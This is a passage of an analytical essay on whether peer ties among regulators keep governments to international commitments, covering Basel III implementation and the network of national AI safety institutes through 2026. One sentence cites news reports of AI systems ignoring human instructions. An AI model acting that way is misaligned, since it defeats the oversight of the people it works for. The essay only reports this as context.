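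The other component concerned securitisations that banks hold for trading. The Basel standard had a temporary rule for these, and the United States had made it permanent. The agencies said they were waiting for the Committee to finish revising the whole framework for trading risks. Congress had not restricted the agencies on this point, so their excuse was weaker.

The EU's problems were more serious. The reviewers objected to how its rules on banks' own models treated loans to small businesses, companies and governments, according to the Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union concluded* (2014). They gave its rules on counterparty risk the lowest grade. The Basel standard requires banks to hold capital against the chance that the other party to a derivative contract becomes less creditworthy, which would reduce the contract's value, but the EU had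 exempted some derivatives.

The discount for small-business loans works much like the example above. EU law multiplied the capital requirement for these loans by 0.7619, so a bank that would have needed 80 million in capital needed about 61 million. The multiplier is 8 divided by 10.5. Basel III had in effect raised the requirement from 8% to 10.5% by adding a buffer, and the discount cancelled that increase.

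The European Commission's *Statement On Basel Regulatory Consistency Assessment Of Basel III implementation* (2014) called the reviews "a welcome contribution" and then defended most of what the reviewers had criticised. The EU applied Basel standards to all 8,000 of its banks, although the Committee had designed them for large international ones. The 20 banks in the sample had far more capital than the minimum, even after correcting for the deviations. Legislators had introduced the small-business discount because they worried that small firms would lose access to credit.

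Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, was less forgiving, arguing in *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* that better compliance was in the EU's own long-term interest. EU legislators evidently disagreed about the discount, since they extended it to larger loans and added another for infrastructure when they amended the Capital Requirements Regulation in 2019. They also kept exemptions for derivatives when they revised the regulation again in 2024.

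Peer ties seem to influence mainly the agencies that sit on the Committee. The small-business discount and the American ban on ratings both came from legislators, who don't sit on it or have to face its members three times a year. The supervisors who do could fix a good deal themselves, and in the American case they fixed some of it within months, but they had no similar power over Congress or the European Parliament.

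### Pressure from outside the Committee

The IMF and the World Bank cover part of what the peer reviews miss. They assess countries against the Committee's *Core Principles* for supervision, examining both the rules and what supervisors do in practice. Their assessors are mostly not peers in the sense used here, because they work for an international organisation or on its behalf and don't have to follow the same standards themselves. A country that may need to borrow from the IMF has an extra reason to listen to them, which the United States and the larger EU countries rarely have.

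Investors can use a peer review without taking part in it. In 2014 the credit rating agency Fitch argued that fixing the EU's deviations was important for restoring investors' confidence in risk-weighted assets, but recognised that this would require changing EU law, which would be difficult (The Global Treasurer, *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch*, 2014). The later amendments suggest that investors did not push very hard. They may have had little reason to, if the Commission was right that the largest banks had ample spare capital. An investor worried about a particular bank can look at its actual capital instead of the legal minimum.

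Host countries can apply stronger pressure by refusing to let a foreign bank in. After the Bank of Credit and Commerce International collapsed in a huge fraud in 1991, Congress passed a law that generally requires the Federal Reserve to be satisfied with a foreign bank's supervision at home before the bank can open an American branch. A country whose banks want to do business in the United States therefore has good reason to supervise them properly, whatever its officials think of their colleagues in Basel.

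This kind of pressure works best against countries whose banks need access to foreign markets more than those markets need them. A small financial centre would suffer serious harm if the United States shut out its banks. But few governments would want to shut out the big American or European banks over a risk weight, and the United States and the EU knew this when the Committee graded them.

It is therefore hard to say how much of the Committee's success is due to peer ties. They probably matter most for technical rules that few investors or politicians have heard of. Nobody outside the supervisory agencies was likely to punish the United States for leaving out a requirement about how banks assign borrowers to rating systems.

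### Slaughter and Verdier on networks of officials

Anne-Marie Slaughter, a scholar of international law, made the best-known case for groups like the Basel Committee in *A New World Order* (2004). She argued that regulators, judges and legislators have their own contacts abroad, so it is misleading to think of states as single actors that deal with one another through their foreign ministries. Through these networks, officials exchange information, help one another enforce national laws and bring their rules closer together. They can respond to global problems without a world government because they keep the powers they already have at home.

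Slaughter thought officials would keep to common standards partly because they want a good reputation among people who understand their work. A network can also help an official resist pressure at home. If a minister wants the head of supervision to go easy on a failing bank with political connections, the supervisor can reply that colleagues abroad would notice and that the country's other banks might suffer for it. The director of institute B made much the same argument in the earlier thought experiment.

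Pierre-Hugues Verdier, also a scholar of international law, replied in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009). He pointed out that regulators answer to politicians at home, who are often influenced by the industries being regulated. Regulators will therefore cooperate with foreign colleagues when this suits the people they answer to. A network can work well when countries only need to agree on a common method. But some standards burden one country more than another, or give each country a reason to cheat once the others have complied. Verdier expected networks to do badly with such standards because they have no good way to compensate the losers or punish the cheats. He supported this with examples from banking, securities and competition law.

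The 2014 reviews give both Slaughter and Verdier some support. Foreign supervisors persuaded American agencies to write down requirements for banks' models, as Slaughter would expect. The EU's small-business discount seems to fit Verdier's account much better. European legislators thought full compliance would cost their economies too much, and a bad grade from the Committee didn't change their minds.

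Verdier wrote before the Committee began its reviews, which have made deviations much easier to see. That visibility should help when a country has drifted from a standard carelessly or when its officials are embarrassed by the deviation. It helps less when a government is willing to defend the deviation in public, as the Commission did on the day its grade came out.

Slaughter's argument also depends on an official who wants to keep to the standard and could use support. If a new government appoints a head of supervision who dislikes the standard as much as the minister does, the other supervisors have nobody to support.

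## Basel standards through changes of government

American bank supervisors have kept their seats on the Basel Committee under every president since Gerald Ford. Most of those presidents were content to have them there, so their terms are weak evidence about peer ties. The useful cases are those in which a new government disliked what its supervisors were doing in Basel or had other plans for the banks. Supervisors under such a government might still attend meetings and agree to new standards, but turning those standards into national rules has been by far the least reliable step.

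### The letter to Janet Yellen

On 31 January 2017, eleven days after Trump first took office, the Republican congressman Patrick McHenry wrote to Janet Yellen, chair of the Federal Reserve. McHenry, vice-chairman of the House committee that oversees the Fed, told her that it "must cease all attempts to negotiate binding standards burdening American business" until Trump had appointed his own officials, according to a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal (2017). His demand covered the Basel Committee, the Financial Stability Board (which monitors the world's financial system) and a body for insurance supervisors.

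McHenry asked for a pause, which ABA Banking Journal's *Rep. McHenry to Yellen* (2017) described as a temporary withdrawal. He also objected to what the Fed had already agreed to abroad, and wanted Trump to review past agreements that had "unfairly penalized the American financial system", as quoted in Duke University's *Increasing Transparency at the Financial Stability Board and Basel Committee* (2017). The Basel Committee was then trying to finish the last part of Basel III, the standards it had begun after the 2008 crisis. Smith (2017) pointed out in *Read the Full Cease-and-Desist Letter a Senior Congressman Just Sent* that a pause would have delayed that work further.

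Yellen refused McHenry's request in a reply of 10 February, writing that the Fed had the authority and the responsibility to consult foreign regulators. She said international standards did not bind the United States unless its authorities adopted them under American law, and that the Fed had sometimes adopted different standards. She added that taking part let the Fed shape the standards in ways that helped American banks compete. Five days later McHenry pressed her again at a hearing, where the committee's chairman asked whether the administration had authorised the Fed to join one set of talks. According to the Los Angeles Times (2017), Yellen answered, "We participate regularly as part of our established responsibilities."

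The talks continued with Daniel Tarullo, a Fed governor whom Obama had appointed, taking part until he resigned in April, when Jerome Powell took over. Randal Quarles, Trump's choice to lead bank supervision at the Fed, arrived in the autumn and said the deal was "quite close before I stepped into the building," according to Fox Business' *Trump Team Keeps Approach to Global Financial Rules, for Now*. He saw merit in making different countries' approaches comparable, and the Treasury also backed the deal. On 7 December the Committee and the governors who oversee it announced the final package, and the three American banking agencies publicly supported it.

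McHenry did not object. He told the reporter that he had wanted to stop "Obama-era bureaucrats like Daniel Tarullo" from negotiating, and that Trump's appointees should be free to deal with foreign regulators as they saw fit.

This was a milder test than the letter's tone suggests. McHenry could embarrass Yellen but couldn't give her orders, and her term as chair ran until February 2018. The White House didn't take up his demand either. Three days after the letter, Trump signed an executive order whose principles included advancing American interests in international regulatory negotiations, which implies taking part in them. Some Trump officials complained of "mission creep" in the international bodies, but others became more active. By January 2018, officials from the agency that regulates derivatives led seven international committees, 40% more than a year earlier.

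Yellen's reported arguments also had little to do with peers. She cited American law and interests, and did not tell McHenry that foreign supervisors were counting on her. She may have believed this but left it out because it would have been a poor argument to use on a man complaining about "global bureaucrats in foreign lands". But her independence from Congress and the White House is enough to explain why she kept attending, though not why Quarles and the Treasury then accepted the deal.

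### What the deal required of American banks

The output floor was the most disputed part of the package. Banks' own models often give much lower risk-weighted assets than the Committee's standard method. The floor limits the difference by requiring a bank's total to be at least 72.5% of the standard figure.

Suppose the standard method gives a bank risk-weighted assets of 100 billion and its own models give 60 billion. At a minimum of 8%, the floor makes this difference:

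Without the floor: 60 billion × 8% = 4.8 billion

With the floor: 72.5 billion × 8% = 5.8 billion

The bank needs another 1 billion of capital, so European governments whose banks relied heavily on models fought over the percentage. The governors had been due to approve the package in January 2017, before McHenry wrote his letter, but postponed the meeting because members had not agreed on the percentage.

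American banks had much less to lose because, since the crisis, Congress had required large banks to meet their minimum under a standard calculation as well as under their own models, which was in effect a stricter floor. Debevoise's *Basel Committee Finalizes Post-Crisis Capital Reforms* (2017) noted that the package would burden European banks disproportionately. An administration that put American business first could therefore favor the package for its own reasons.

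The American agencies also promised very little. In the Federal Reserve's *U.S. banking agencies support conclusion of reforms to international capital standards* (2017), they committed to "consider how to appropriately apply" the package and to put any changes through the usual public consultation, but set no date for doing so.

### Japan after 2009

In 2009, Japanese voters removed the Liberal Democratic Party, which had governed almost without a break since 1955. The new coalition gave financial services to Shizuka Kamei, the leader of one of its small parties, whose ideas about banks were quite different from the previous government's. Kamei wanted banks to be lenient with struggling small businesses, and within three months he had a law requiring banks to try to ease loan terms when such borrowers asked. Stricter capital standards tend to discourage this kind of leniency, because they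 make risky lending more expensive for a bank.

Japanese officials stayed in the Basel III negotiations all the same. The governors agreed on the new capital minimums in September 2010, and Japan published its rules in March 2012. Foreign supervisors reviewed the rules that year and gave them the top grade. The Liberal Democrats returned to power that December, and the rules took effect in March 2013. The United States and the EU missed the Basel Committee's starting date of January 2013 by a year.

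Japan attended Basel meetings, agreed to the standards and adopted them through two changes of government, the best record of any case here. Kamei might have been a greater obstacle if he had not left office in June 2010, before the governors settled the numbers. The long transition, until 2019, also made the standards easier for Japanese banks to meet.

Japan also had a financial reason to comply, separate from any embarrassment in Basel. When several Japanese banks failed in the late 1990s, foreign lenders charged the survivors extra interest, which traders called the "Japan premium". Japan's biggest banks still borrow and lend a great deal in dollars. A minister who let them fall below the international minimum would have risked raising their borrowing costs, and small firms at home would have borne some of the increase.

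### Basel II in the United States

The Committee had more trouble with Basel II, which it agreed in June 2004. The standard allowed banks with good enough systems to use internal models to set much of their own capital requirement. The American agencies decided to require Basel II only of the very largest banks, roughly a dozen, and to leave thousands of others on versions of the 1988 rules.

Then the agencies asked banks to try out the new calculations, which lowered required capital by about 15% in total and by about a quarter at the median bank. Banks also produced very different estimates for similar loans. The results alarmed members of Congress and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which has to pay depositors when a bank fails. The agencies put off the rule, added safeguards and finished it only in December 2007. Banks then had to run the new calculations alongside the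 old ones until their supervisors were satisfied. The first eight got permission to use the new ones in 2014, ten years after the agreement.

George W. Bush was president from before the Basel II agreement until after the American rule implementing it came out, so a change of government can't explain the delay. The same agencies that had negotiated the agreement failed to implement it on time. Foreign supervisors had ample opportunity to complain in Basel but had little effect.

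It would be unfair to treat the American delay in adopting Basel II simply as bad behaviour, because the 2008 crisis showed that many banks' models had badly underestimated their risks. If the United States had adopted Basel II promptly, its largest banks might have entered the crisis with even less capital. Other countries that successfully pressed it to keep its commitment would have been enforcing a flawed standard.

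### The last Basel III rules in December 2026

The package of December 2017 was due to take effect in 2022, and the Committee moved this to January 2023 because of the pandemic. Almost four years after the later date, the position of five important members was as follows:

| Member | Most of the package | New rules on trading risk |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | In force for internationally active banks since March 2024 | In force since March 2024 |
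| Canada | In force since 2023, but the regulator has stopped raising the output floor towards 72.5% | In force since the 2024 financial year |
| European Union | In force since January 2025 | Due in January 2027, with an offset until the end of 2029 |
| United Kingdom | Due in January 2027 | Due in January 2027, with the part on banks' own models a year later |
| United States | Proposed in March 2026, not yet final | Proposed in March 2026, not yet final |

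The United States has tried twice to implement the Basel standard. In 2023, under Biden, the agencies proposed a rule that was tougher than the standard and would have raised large banks' capital requirements by an estimated 16%. It failed because Congress, the banks and some Fed governors opposed it, according to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026). Officials suggested a less strict version in 2024, but it went no further. In March 2026 the agencies, now led by Trump's appointees, proposed a version that would slightly reduce requirements for large banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026). It drops the output floor, as Wilkes (2026) reported in *Europe's next chore*, but it also stops banks from using their own models for ordinary loans, where the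 floor would have mattered most. It sets no deadline for banks to comply, as Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) noted in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*. On 1 December 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Fed's head of supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year, as Schroeder (2026) reported in *Bowman*.

The EU has been quicker with most of the package. The exception is the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, which covers losses on what banks buy and sell in the markets. The Commission postponed it to January 2026 and then to January 2027 because other countries were not making progress. According to the Council of the EU, the second postponement was the last the law allowed the Commission to make.

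In June 2026 the Commission put forward a multiplier that banks could apply for three years to cancel any increase in capital requirements under the new calculations, according to MLex's *Bank-specific multiplier to offset Basel III rules put forward by EU Commission* (2026). The EU's discount for small-business loans had cancelled an earlier increase in the same way. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026) called the measure a delay, but the new calculations would still start in January 2027. Governments and the European Parliament had up to six months to veto the measure.

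The Commission may not return to the original standard when the three years end. It planned to start work in 2026 on permanent changes that would keep European banks level with American ones (Wilkes, 2026, *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*). It was still working on the content of those changes in early December (Wilkes, 2026, *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*).

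Britain also waited for Washington. Its regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, first proposed to apply the standards from January 2025, then postponed the start three times, once under the Conservatives and twice under Labour. It said it postponed the last time, in January 2025, because it needed more clarity about American plans. The Labour government had made growth its priority and welcomed the delay, but the delays had begun before it took office. By November 2026 the large British banks knew roughly what to expect. Mok (2026) reports in *UK banks face divergent Basel 3.1 capital outcomes* that Lloyds expected to gain, while Barclays faced an increase in risk-weighted assets that could cancel out relief elsewhere.

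Trading rules were still a problem, because small differences in the American version made it more attractive for banks to use their own models. Wilkes (2026) reported in *PRA struggles to follow Fed's FRTB modelling moves* that the British regulator was struggling to match the American version.

Unlike in Downs and colleagues' tariff model, fear of retaliation did not keep countries to their commitments under Basel. When the United States delayed its rules, the Europeans and the British loosened or delayed their own, but mainly to protect their banks, and there is little sign that this worried Washington. Their response spread the delay instead of ending it, and peer ties may have contributed, since supervisors who meet several times a year know how late the others are.

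Still, nobody has openly abandoned the package. Maria Luís Albuquerque, the EU's commissioner for financial services, presented the offset as compatible with "our commitment to the Basel standards". The American agencies described their proposal as carrying out the final parts of Basel III, although avoiding the Basel name would have pleased McHenry's old allies. The agencies may care what their peers think, and may also find the name useful for a rule that lowers capital requirements.

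### The climate network the Americans left

The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS) is a group of central banks and supervisors that studies the risks climate change poses to banks and the economy. Eight of them, none American, founded it in Paris in December 2017. The Federal Reserve joined in December 2020, a few weeks after Biden's election, and left on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump's second inauguration. It said the group's work had spread beyond the Fed's legal mandate. Two other US bank supervisors, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, left within weeks.

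The timing weighs against the view that peer ties kept the Fed in the Basel Committee in 2017, when it refused a public demand to stop attending. Many of the same institutions belong to both groups, and their officials knew one another well, but the Fed still left the other group in 2025, before the new president had taken office.

Length of membership may explain some of the difference, since the Fed had spent four years in the NGFS and more than forty in the Basel Committee. A likelier explanation is that the Fed needed the Basel Committee for its main job, which plainly includes supervising bank capital, and didn't need the NGFS. Many Republicans thought climate change was outside a bank supervisor's job, so staying in the NGFS would have given them a reason to attack the Fed without giving the Fed much in return.

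The NGFS carried on without them, still with more than 140 members and a secretariat run by the Banque de France. In May 2025 it published its first short-term scenarios, which supervisors can use to test how banks would cope with climate shocks up to 2030. In one scenario, heatwaves, droughts and storms strike in quick succession. In another, governments put off climate policy and then introduce it abruptly. At the end of that year, *Nature* retracted a study whose damage estimates the NGFS had used in its long-term scenarios, a setback unrelated to the American exits.

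The NGFS's survival is less impressive than it might seem, because the United States was never its leading member. The group started without American help and could continue without it. The effect on American supervision was greater. In October 2025 the three agencies withdrew the principles on managing climate risk that they had issued for large banks two years earlier.

The Americans remained on the Basel Committee, which took more account of their views. In 2023 it had consulted on requiring banks to disclose their climate risks, but in June 2025 it published a disclosure framework that each country could choose whether to adopt. Other members probably had doubts too, but a voluntary framework let the Americans stay on the Committee without promising to adopt it. The AI institutes did something similar later that year, when they removed "safety" from the Network's name.

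### Explanations from power and interest

Political scientists have proposed several reasons why countries follow Basel standards, and most of these leave little work for friendship or embarrassment among supervisors.

Beth Simmons, in *The International Politics of Harmonization* (2001), emphasised market pressure. Once the leading financial centre adopts a rule, regulators elsewhere have to decide whether to copy it. They have good reason to copy rules on bank capital, because lenders and customers may distrust banks that hold less than the new norm. Market pressure explains Japan's case better than peer ties do. Japanese banks had already suffered from foreign lenders' distrust, so their supervisors did not need colleagues in Basel to remind them of the risk. Market pressure explains much less about recent years, when investors did not noticeably punish the banks of countries that adopted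 the standards late.

The economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz made a strong version of this argument in their reply to McHenry, Money and Banking's *An Open Letter to Congressman Patrick McHenry*. They found it "impossible to believe" that the United States would choose not to meet global standards. If it fell short, they wrote, other countries would hesitate to let their banks deal with American ones, so America's leading international banks would "have no choice" but to comply. Nine years later the United States had not adopted the package, and foreign governments had responded by relaxing their own rules. American banks were still well capitalised under the older American rules, so foreigners had little reason to fear them, but this means the banks' capital reassured people much more than compliance with the latest standard did.

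*Redistributive Cooperation* (Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors, 1998) argues that the 1988 Basel standard resulted from American pressure. Congress wanted banks to hold more capital after the Latin American debt crisis, and American banks complained that this would help their foreign rivals, especially Japanese banks. The United States first agreed on a joint standard with Britain. Other countries then gave in, faced with the possibility that New York and London would apply the standard to their banks anyway. On this account, the standard shifted costs from American banks to foreign ones.

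The agreement of December 2017 fits this pattern well. An administration that distrusted international bodies accepted a package that would bind European banks more tightly than American ones. Peer ties might explain why Quarles trusted a text that others had negotiated, but he would have had much more reason to hesitate if American banks had been the main losers. Oatley and Nabors's account explains what followed less well. If the United States had wanted to burden European banks, we would expect it to have adopted the package quickly, so that the Europeans had no excuse to wait.

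Daniel Drezner's *All Politics Is Global* (2007) offers a simpler account of the delays. Drezner argued that global rules work when the governments with the largest markets, chiefly the United States and the EU, agree on them. If they don't, a standard may exist formally while countries follow different rules. American reluctance was enough to make the EU and Britain delay and Canada freeze its output floor. The ties among these supervisors were as close in 2025 as in 2017, so they can't explain the change. Japan is the exception, because it applied the whole package to its largest banks without waiting for other countries.

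In *Regulating Capital* (2007), David Singer described regulators as caught between legislators who demand stability after a crisis and firms that complain about foreign competition. An international standard helps regulators satisfy both, because foreign firms must meet it too. By this logic, regulators should lose interest in tough standards as the memory of a crisis fades and legislators worry more about credit and growth.

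That is close to what happened in the United States. After 2008 American regulators pushed for higher capital requirements worldwide, but by December 2025 nearly all the Republicans on McHenry's old committee were urging regulators not to restrict credit unnecessarily, according to the House Financial Services Committee's *Committee Republicans Call for Balanced Approach to Basel III Endgame Capital Rules* (2025). Singer's account explains the failure of the 2023 proposal better than peer ties do, because the regulators who proposed it were on good terms with their foreign colleagues and lost to opponents at home. It also helps explain the climate exits, since the Fed had political reasons to leave and no financial crisis had made legislators want it to stay.

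Singer had also commented on McHenry's letter when it appeared, in an article titled *Congress could limit the Fed's independence and hurt the U.S. economy*. The Fed's independence was a domestic safeguard, which allowed Yellen to refuse McHenry. It did not protect the Fed's membership of the NGFS in 2025, because the Fed itself chose to leave.

Tarullo, whom McHenry later singled out, wrote one of the most thorough criticisms of Basel II before he joined the Fed. *Banking on Basel* (2008) argued that a standard relying on banks' internal models was a poor basis for an international agreement. A French supervisor can read the American rule but can't see inside an American bank's model, and so can't tell whether the American supervisor was right to approve it. Each country then has to trust the others where they are most tempted to favour their own banks, and can't put much pressure on them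 because it can't see what they have done. This problem explains Basel II's troubles better than a lack of contact among supervisors, who met constantly during the five years of negotiations.

Tarullo's argument doesn't apply as well to the delays since 2023. Anyone can see that the American rule is missing.

### Attendance, agreement and adoption

Attendance has lasted best, probably because supervisors mostly make that decision themselves. A trip to Basel costs an agency very little, and an agency that stayed away would lose both information and influence over rules that its banks may have to follow. Even McHenry wanted American officials to return once Trump had chosen them. Russia is the only large member that has stopped attending, and it did not choose to stop.

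Agreement is harder, because a supervisor has to accept a text that somebody at home will dislike. Agreement has still held up well. Members completed Basel III in 2017 despite the letter and a year of argument about the output floor. They reached agreement partly by softening standards where an important member objected, as with the output floor in 2017 and climate disclosure in 2025.

Adopting a Basel standard depends on people who did not negotiate it. Banks comment on the draft, legislators hold hearings, and the process can take so long that a different government has to finish it. The United States agreed to the last package under Trump, tried to adopt it under Biden, and may adopt it on easier terms in Trump's second term. In Japan, adoption survived a change of government, but Japanese banks had strong reasons of their own to want the standard.

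None of these cases is a clear example of anchoring. Peer ties may have had a subtler effect, by making it normal for each new head of supervision to continue their predecessor's work. Quarles did roughly that in 2017, though the deal suited his government anyway.

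## Peer pressure or own interest: what the other nine members did

The Network's nine other members provide a more direct test of anchoring than the Basel cases. When the US changed its policy in 2025, working on AI safety no longer pleased the Americans, so all nine had one less reason to do it. If the Network was anchoring its members, at least one of them should have continued work that it would otherwise have dropped.

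None of the nine had promised to keep an institute. The Seoul statement that the UK government published only commends "the collective work to create or expand" such bodies, and the mission statement is no firmer. But a government without an institute can't do much joint testing or have many results to share, so whether it has one and how well it funds it are reasonable measures of whether it takes that work seriously.

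### The nine institutes before and after

| Member | End of 2024 | Late 2026 | Legal basis | Official reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | No institute; the industry department and the national science agency took part | Australian AI Safety Institute, with A$29.9 million; monitors and tests AI, advises regulators | Government decision | Keeping up with AI's risks and harms |
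| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, with C$50 million over five years; research and testing | Same name and task | Government decision | No change to explain |
| European Commission | AI Office, with about 140 staff planned; testing and regulation | Same name; powers to enforce rules on general-purpose models due from August 2026 | AI Act of 2024 | Dates set in the Act |
| France | Evaluation centre run by existing public bodies | INESIA, which coordinates four public bodies; evaluation and security | Government decision; not a separate legal body | Bringing scattered expertise together |
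| Japan | AI Safety Institute inside a government IT agency; guidance and testing methods | Same name; plans for many more staff | Government decision | Making AI trustworthy enough for wide use |
| Kenya | No dedicated institute; government technology officials took part | Still a member; national AI strategy since March 2025 | None specific to an institute | None |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute inside a research institute, with eight staff on loan | Same name; larger budget planned for 2026 | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Developing AI while building trust in it |
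| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, a university centre set up with S$50 million, doubling as the AI Safety Institute | Same role | Government decision | No change to explain |
| United Kingdom | AI Safety Institute, with about £100 million until 2030; testing and research | AI Security Institute, with about eight times the US centre's budget; much the same work, plus crime | Government decision | National security and crime |

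The amounts cover different periods and different jobs, so they are a poor guide to which government cares most. There is no clear figure for Kenya or for France, whose institute draws on the staff of existing bodies.

### Who changed, and when

The American policy shift didn't spread. Of the nine other members, only Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name. France created INESIA on 31 January 2025, eleven days after Trump's inauguration. Australia announced its institute in November 2025, five months after Lutnick renamed the American one. Japan and Korea were planning to enlarge theirs.

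Some of this was already under way when Trump took office. France wanted an institute in place for the summit it was hosting in February 2025. Korea's parliament passed its AI law almost unanimously on 26 December 2024, and the EU had adopted the AI Act months before the US election. These decisions can't have been reactions to the US policy shift, but their timing doesn't show that the Network caused them.

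The Network may have influenced timing more before the American shift than after it. Canada opened its institute on 12 November 2024, eight days before the San Francisco meeting, and Korea opened one within a week of it. Both governments had already decided to set up institutes, but a meeting where every other country had something to show gave them a good reason to stop delaying.

Australia is the most promising candidate for anchoring. It signed the Seoul statement in May 2024 and joined the Network that November, but a year later it still had no institute, as Australian campaigners kept pointing out. In September 2024 the government had proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI, but the national plan it published in December 2025 relied mostly on existing law instead. Even as it retreated from the guardrails, it went ahead with an institute like those its peers had.

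A more cynical explanation is that the Australian government wanted a cheap concession to people who had hoped for a law. The institute costs A$29.9 million and can't fine anyone. If the government was going to disappoint those people on guardrails, it needed something else to announce, whether or not the Network existed. Cabinet papers might show which motive mattered. On the public record, peer pressure is plausible but not needed to explain what happened.

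Japan's expansion looks like a different kind of peer influence, emulation. The government reportedly aimed to match the British institute's staff of about 200, and nobody had to press it to do so. A minister asking for money can strengthen the case by pointing to a respected foreign body that has more, and regular contact between the two institutes would make the comparison easy. This would count as anchoring only if Japan had otherwise been about to cut back, which it wasn't.

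### Whether governments cited the Network

Two of the other nine members, France and Australia, loosely linked their institutes to international cooperation. The French government presented INESIA as following on from the Seoul summit, and the Australian government said its institute would work with the Network. But this was only one of the Australian institute's tasks, and the reasons for having an institute were domestic ones, to spot new risks and help regulators deal with them. No government seems to have argued in public that it had to keep an institute because other countries expected it to.

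That silence shouldn't count for much. Politicians rarely tell voters that they are spending money to avoid embarrassment abroad.

Canada's public statements are more revealing, because they changed while the Network stayed the same. In June 2025 its new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Canada would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". By September 2026 he was calling AI safety a key government priority, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The news had changed in between. The same report mentions global alarm in the preceding weeks over warnings about AI's dangers to people, and a second report the next day mentions documented cases of AI systems ignoring human instructions.

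The Canadian institute survived the cooler period because the 2024 budget had already funded it for five years, and the money would keep coming unless the government acted to stop it. This is probably the most common reason that small public bodies survive a minister's indifference.

### Whether a statute helped

If domestic law holds members to their promises better than peer pressure does, the EU and Korea should have been steadier than the rest, and both were steady. The AI Act gives the AI Office duties that a commissioner can't cancel just by announcing it, and the office's staff kept preparing to enforce the rules on general-purpose models through two years of American complaints.

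The law offered only limited protection, though. On 11 February 2025, the day Vance spoke in Paris, the Commission published a work programme that withdrew its proposal on liability for harm caused by AI. The Commission said governments and the European Parliament were unlikely to agree on the text, and denied that it was giving in to Washington. In November it proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI. The EU kept the rules that it had both enacted and was about to enforce, and was more flexible about the rest.

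Korea's law is weaker on this point. It says the science minister "may" operate an AI safety institute, so a minister could legally choose not to. The law did help the institute through a political upheaval. Parliament had impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol twelve days before passing it, and the opposition's Lee Jae-myung won the election that followed in June 2025. Korea is the only one of the nine where a rival party took over after the Network's launch, which makes it the closest parallel to the United States. But Lee wanted Korea to become one of the world's leading AI powers and his party had voted for the law, so he did not oppose the institute, and neither the law nor the Network had to restrain him.

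The seven members without such a statute did about as well. Canada, Japan and Singapore kept their institutes' names and tasks, France and Australia built new institutes, and Britain's grew. The results differ too little to show that a statute matters.

The other nine members' experience can't show that a statute is unnecessary either. A statute, like peer pressure, is most useful when a government wants to stop AI safety work, and none of the nine had a new government that distrusted that work the way Trump's did.

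### Britain's change from "safety" to "security"

Britain came closest to following the Americans. On 14 February 2025, less than four weeks after Trump's inauguration, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on the use of AI for weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. Three days earlier, neither Britain nor the United States had signed the declaration at the Paris summit, as MIA's *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use* (2025) reported.

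The timing is suspicious, and so is the government's statement that the institute would not focus on freedom of speech. The institute was best known for testing whether models can help make biological weapons, so this was an odd thing to rule out unless ministers expected someone to accuse it of censorship. Four months later, Lutnick made that accusation about the American institute's earlier work.

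Britain was also delaying legislation. Labour had promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models, and in November 2024 Kyle still planned a law that would impose them and make the institute independent of ministers. In the month the institute was renamed, Labour sources told the Guardian that the bill was late partly because the government wanted to stay close to the Trump administration.

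On the other hand, much of the new emphasis predated the change of US president. The British institute had worked on weapons and hacking from the beginning. The government had published a plan to speed up the use of AI across the economy on 13 January, a week before the inauguration, and British voters care about crime whoever is US president. Britain also wasn't copying the American institute's new name, because that institute hadn't been renamed yet.

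The institute's later actions are a better guide to its priorities than the announcement. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on how to make AI systems do what people intend, with the Canadian institute as one of its partners. This is AI safety research in the most traditional sense. If the government had lost interest in the subject, it could easily have dropped it five months earlier.

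US politics probably explains the date of the renaming and the line about free speech, and British politics probably explains most of the rest. If Trump had lost the election, Kyle might well have given the institute more work on crime, but it is harder to see why he would have renamed it that week.

The other members had no visible influence on the British institute. There is no sign that they objected to its new name, and they deserve little credit for the work it continued, because British ministers still wanted to know what the models could do. By September 2026 Britain had a new prime minister from the same party, Andy Burnham, and the institute carried on under him.

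### New forums in 2026

In June 2026 the United States gave the other members a strong reason to worry about depending on it. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models and ordered the company to block every foreign national from using them, including its own staff. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. The controls ended on 30 June.

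Emmanuel Macron was glad that American officials had recognised the danger but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore*. As worded, the order applied to testers at foreign institutes too. Ten institutes had spent 18 months agreeing on how to test models, and the order could leave nine of them with no new models to test.

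National leaders started the governments' next big initiative themselves. In *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) described how Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Canada's Mark Carney to recruit him, and Carney agreed within ten minutes. Leaders and their aides told them that the United States was reluctant to deal with the risks.

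The result was the Call for Control, launched at the UN General Assembly on 21 September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission as its first signatories. Five belong to the Network: Australia, Canada, the Commission, Kenya and Singapore. France, Japan, Korea and Britain were not on the list, nor were the United States and China. The call remained open to other signatories.

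The Call asks for much more than the Network ever did. Companies would have to let qualified outsiders test their models before release. Governments would coordinate their standards and report serious incidents to one another. UN members would explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The signatories called for these measures but did not commit to carrying them out.

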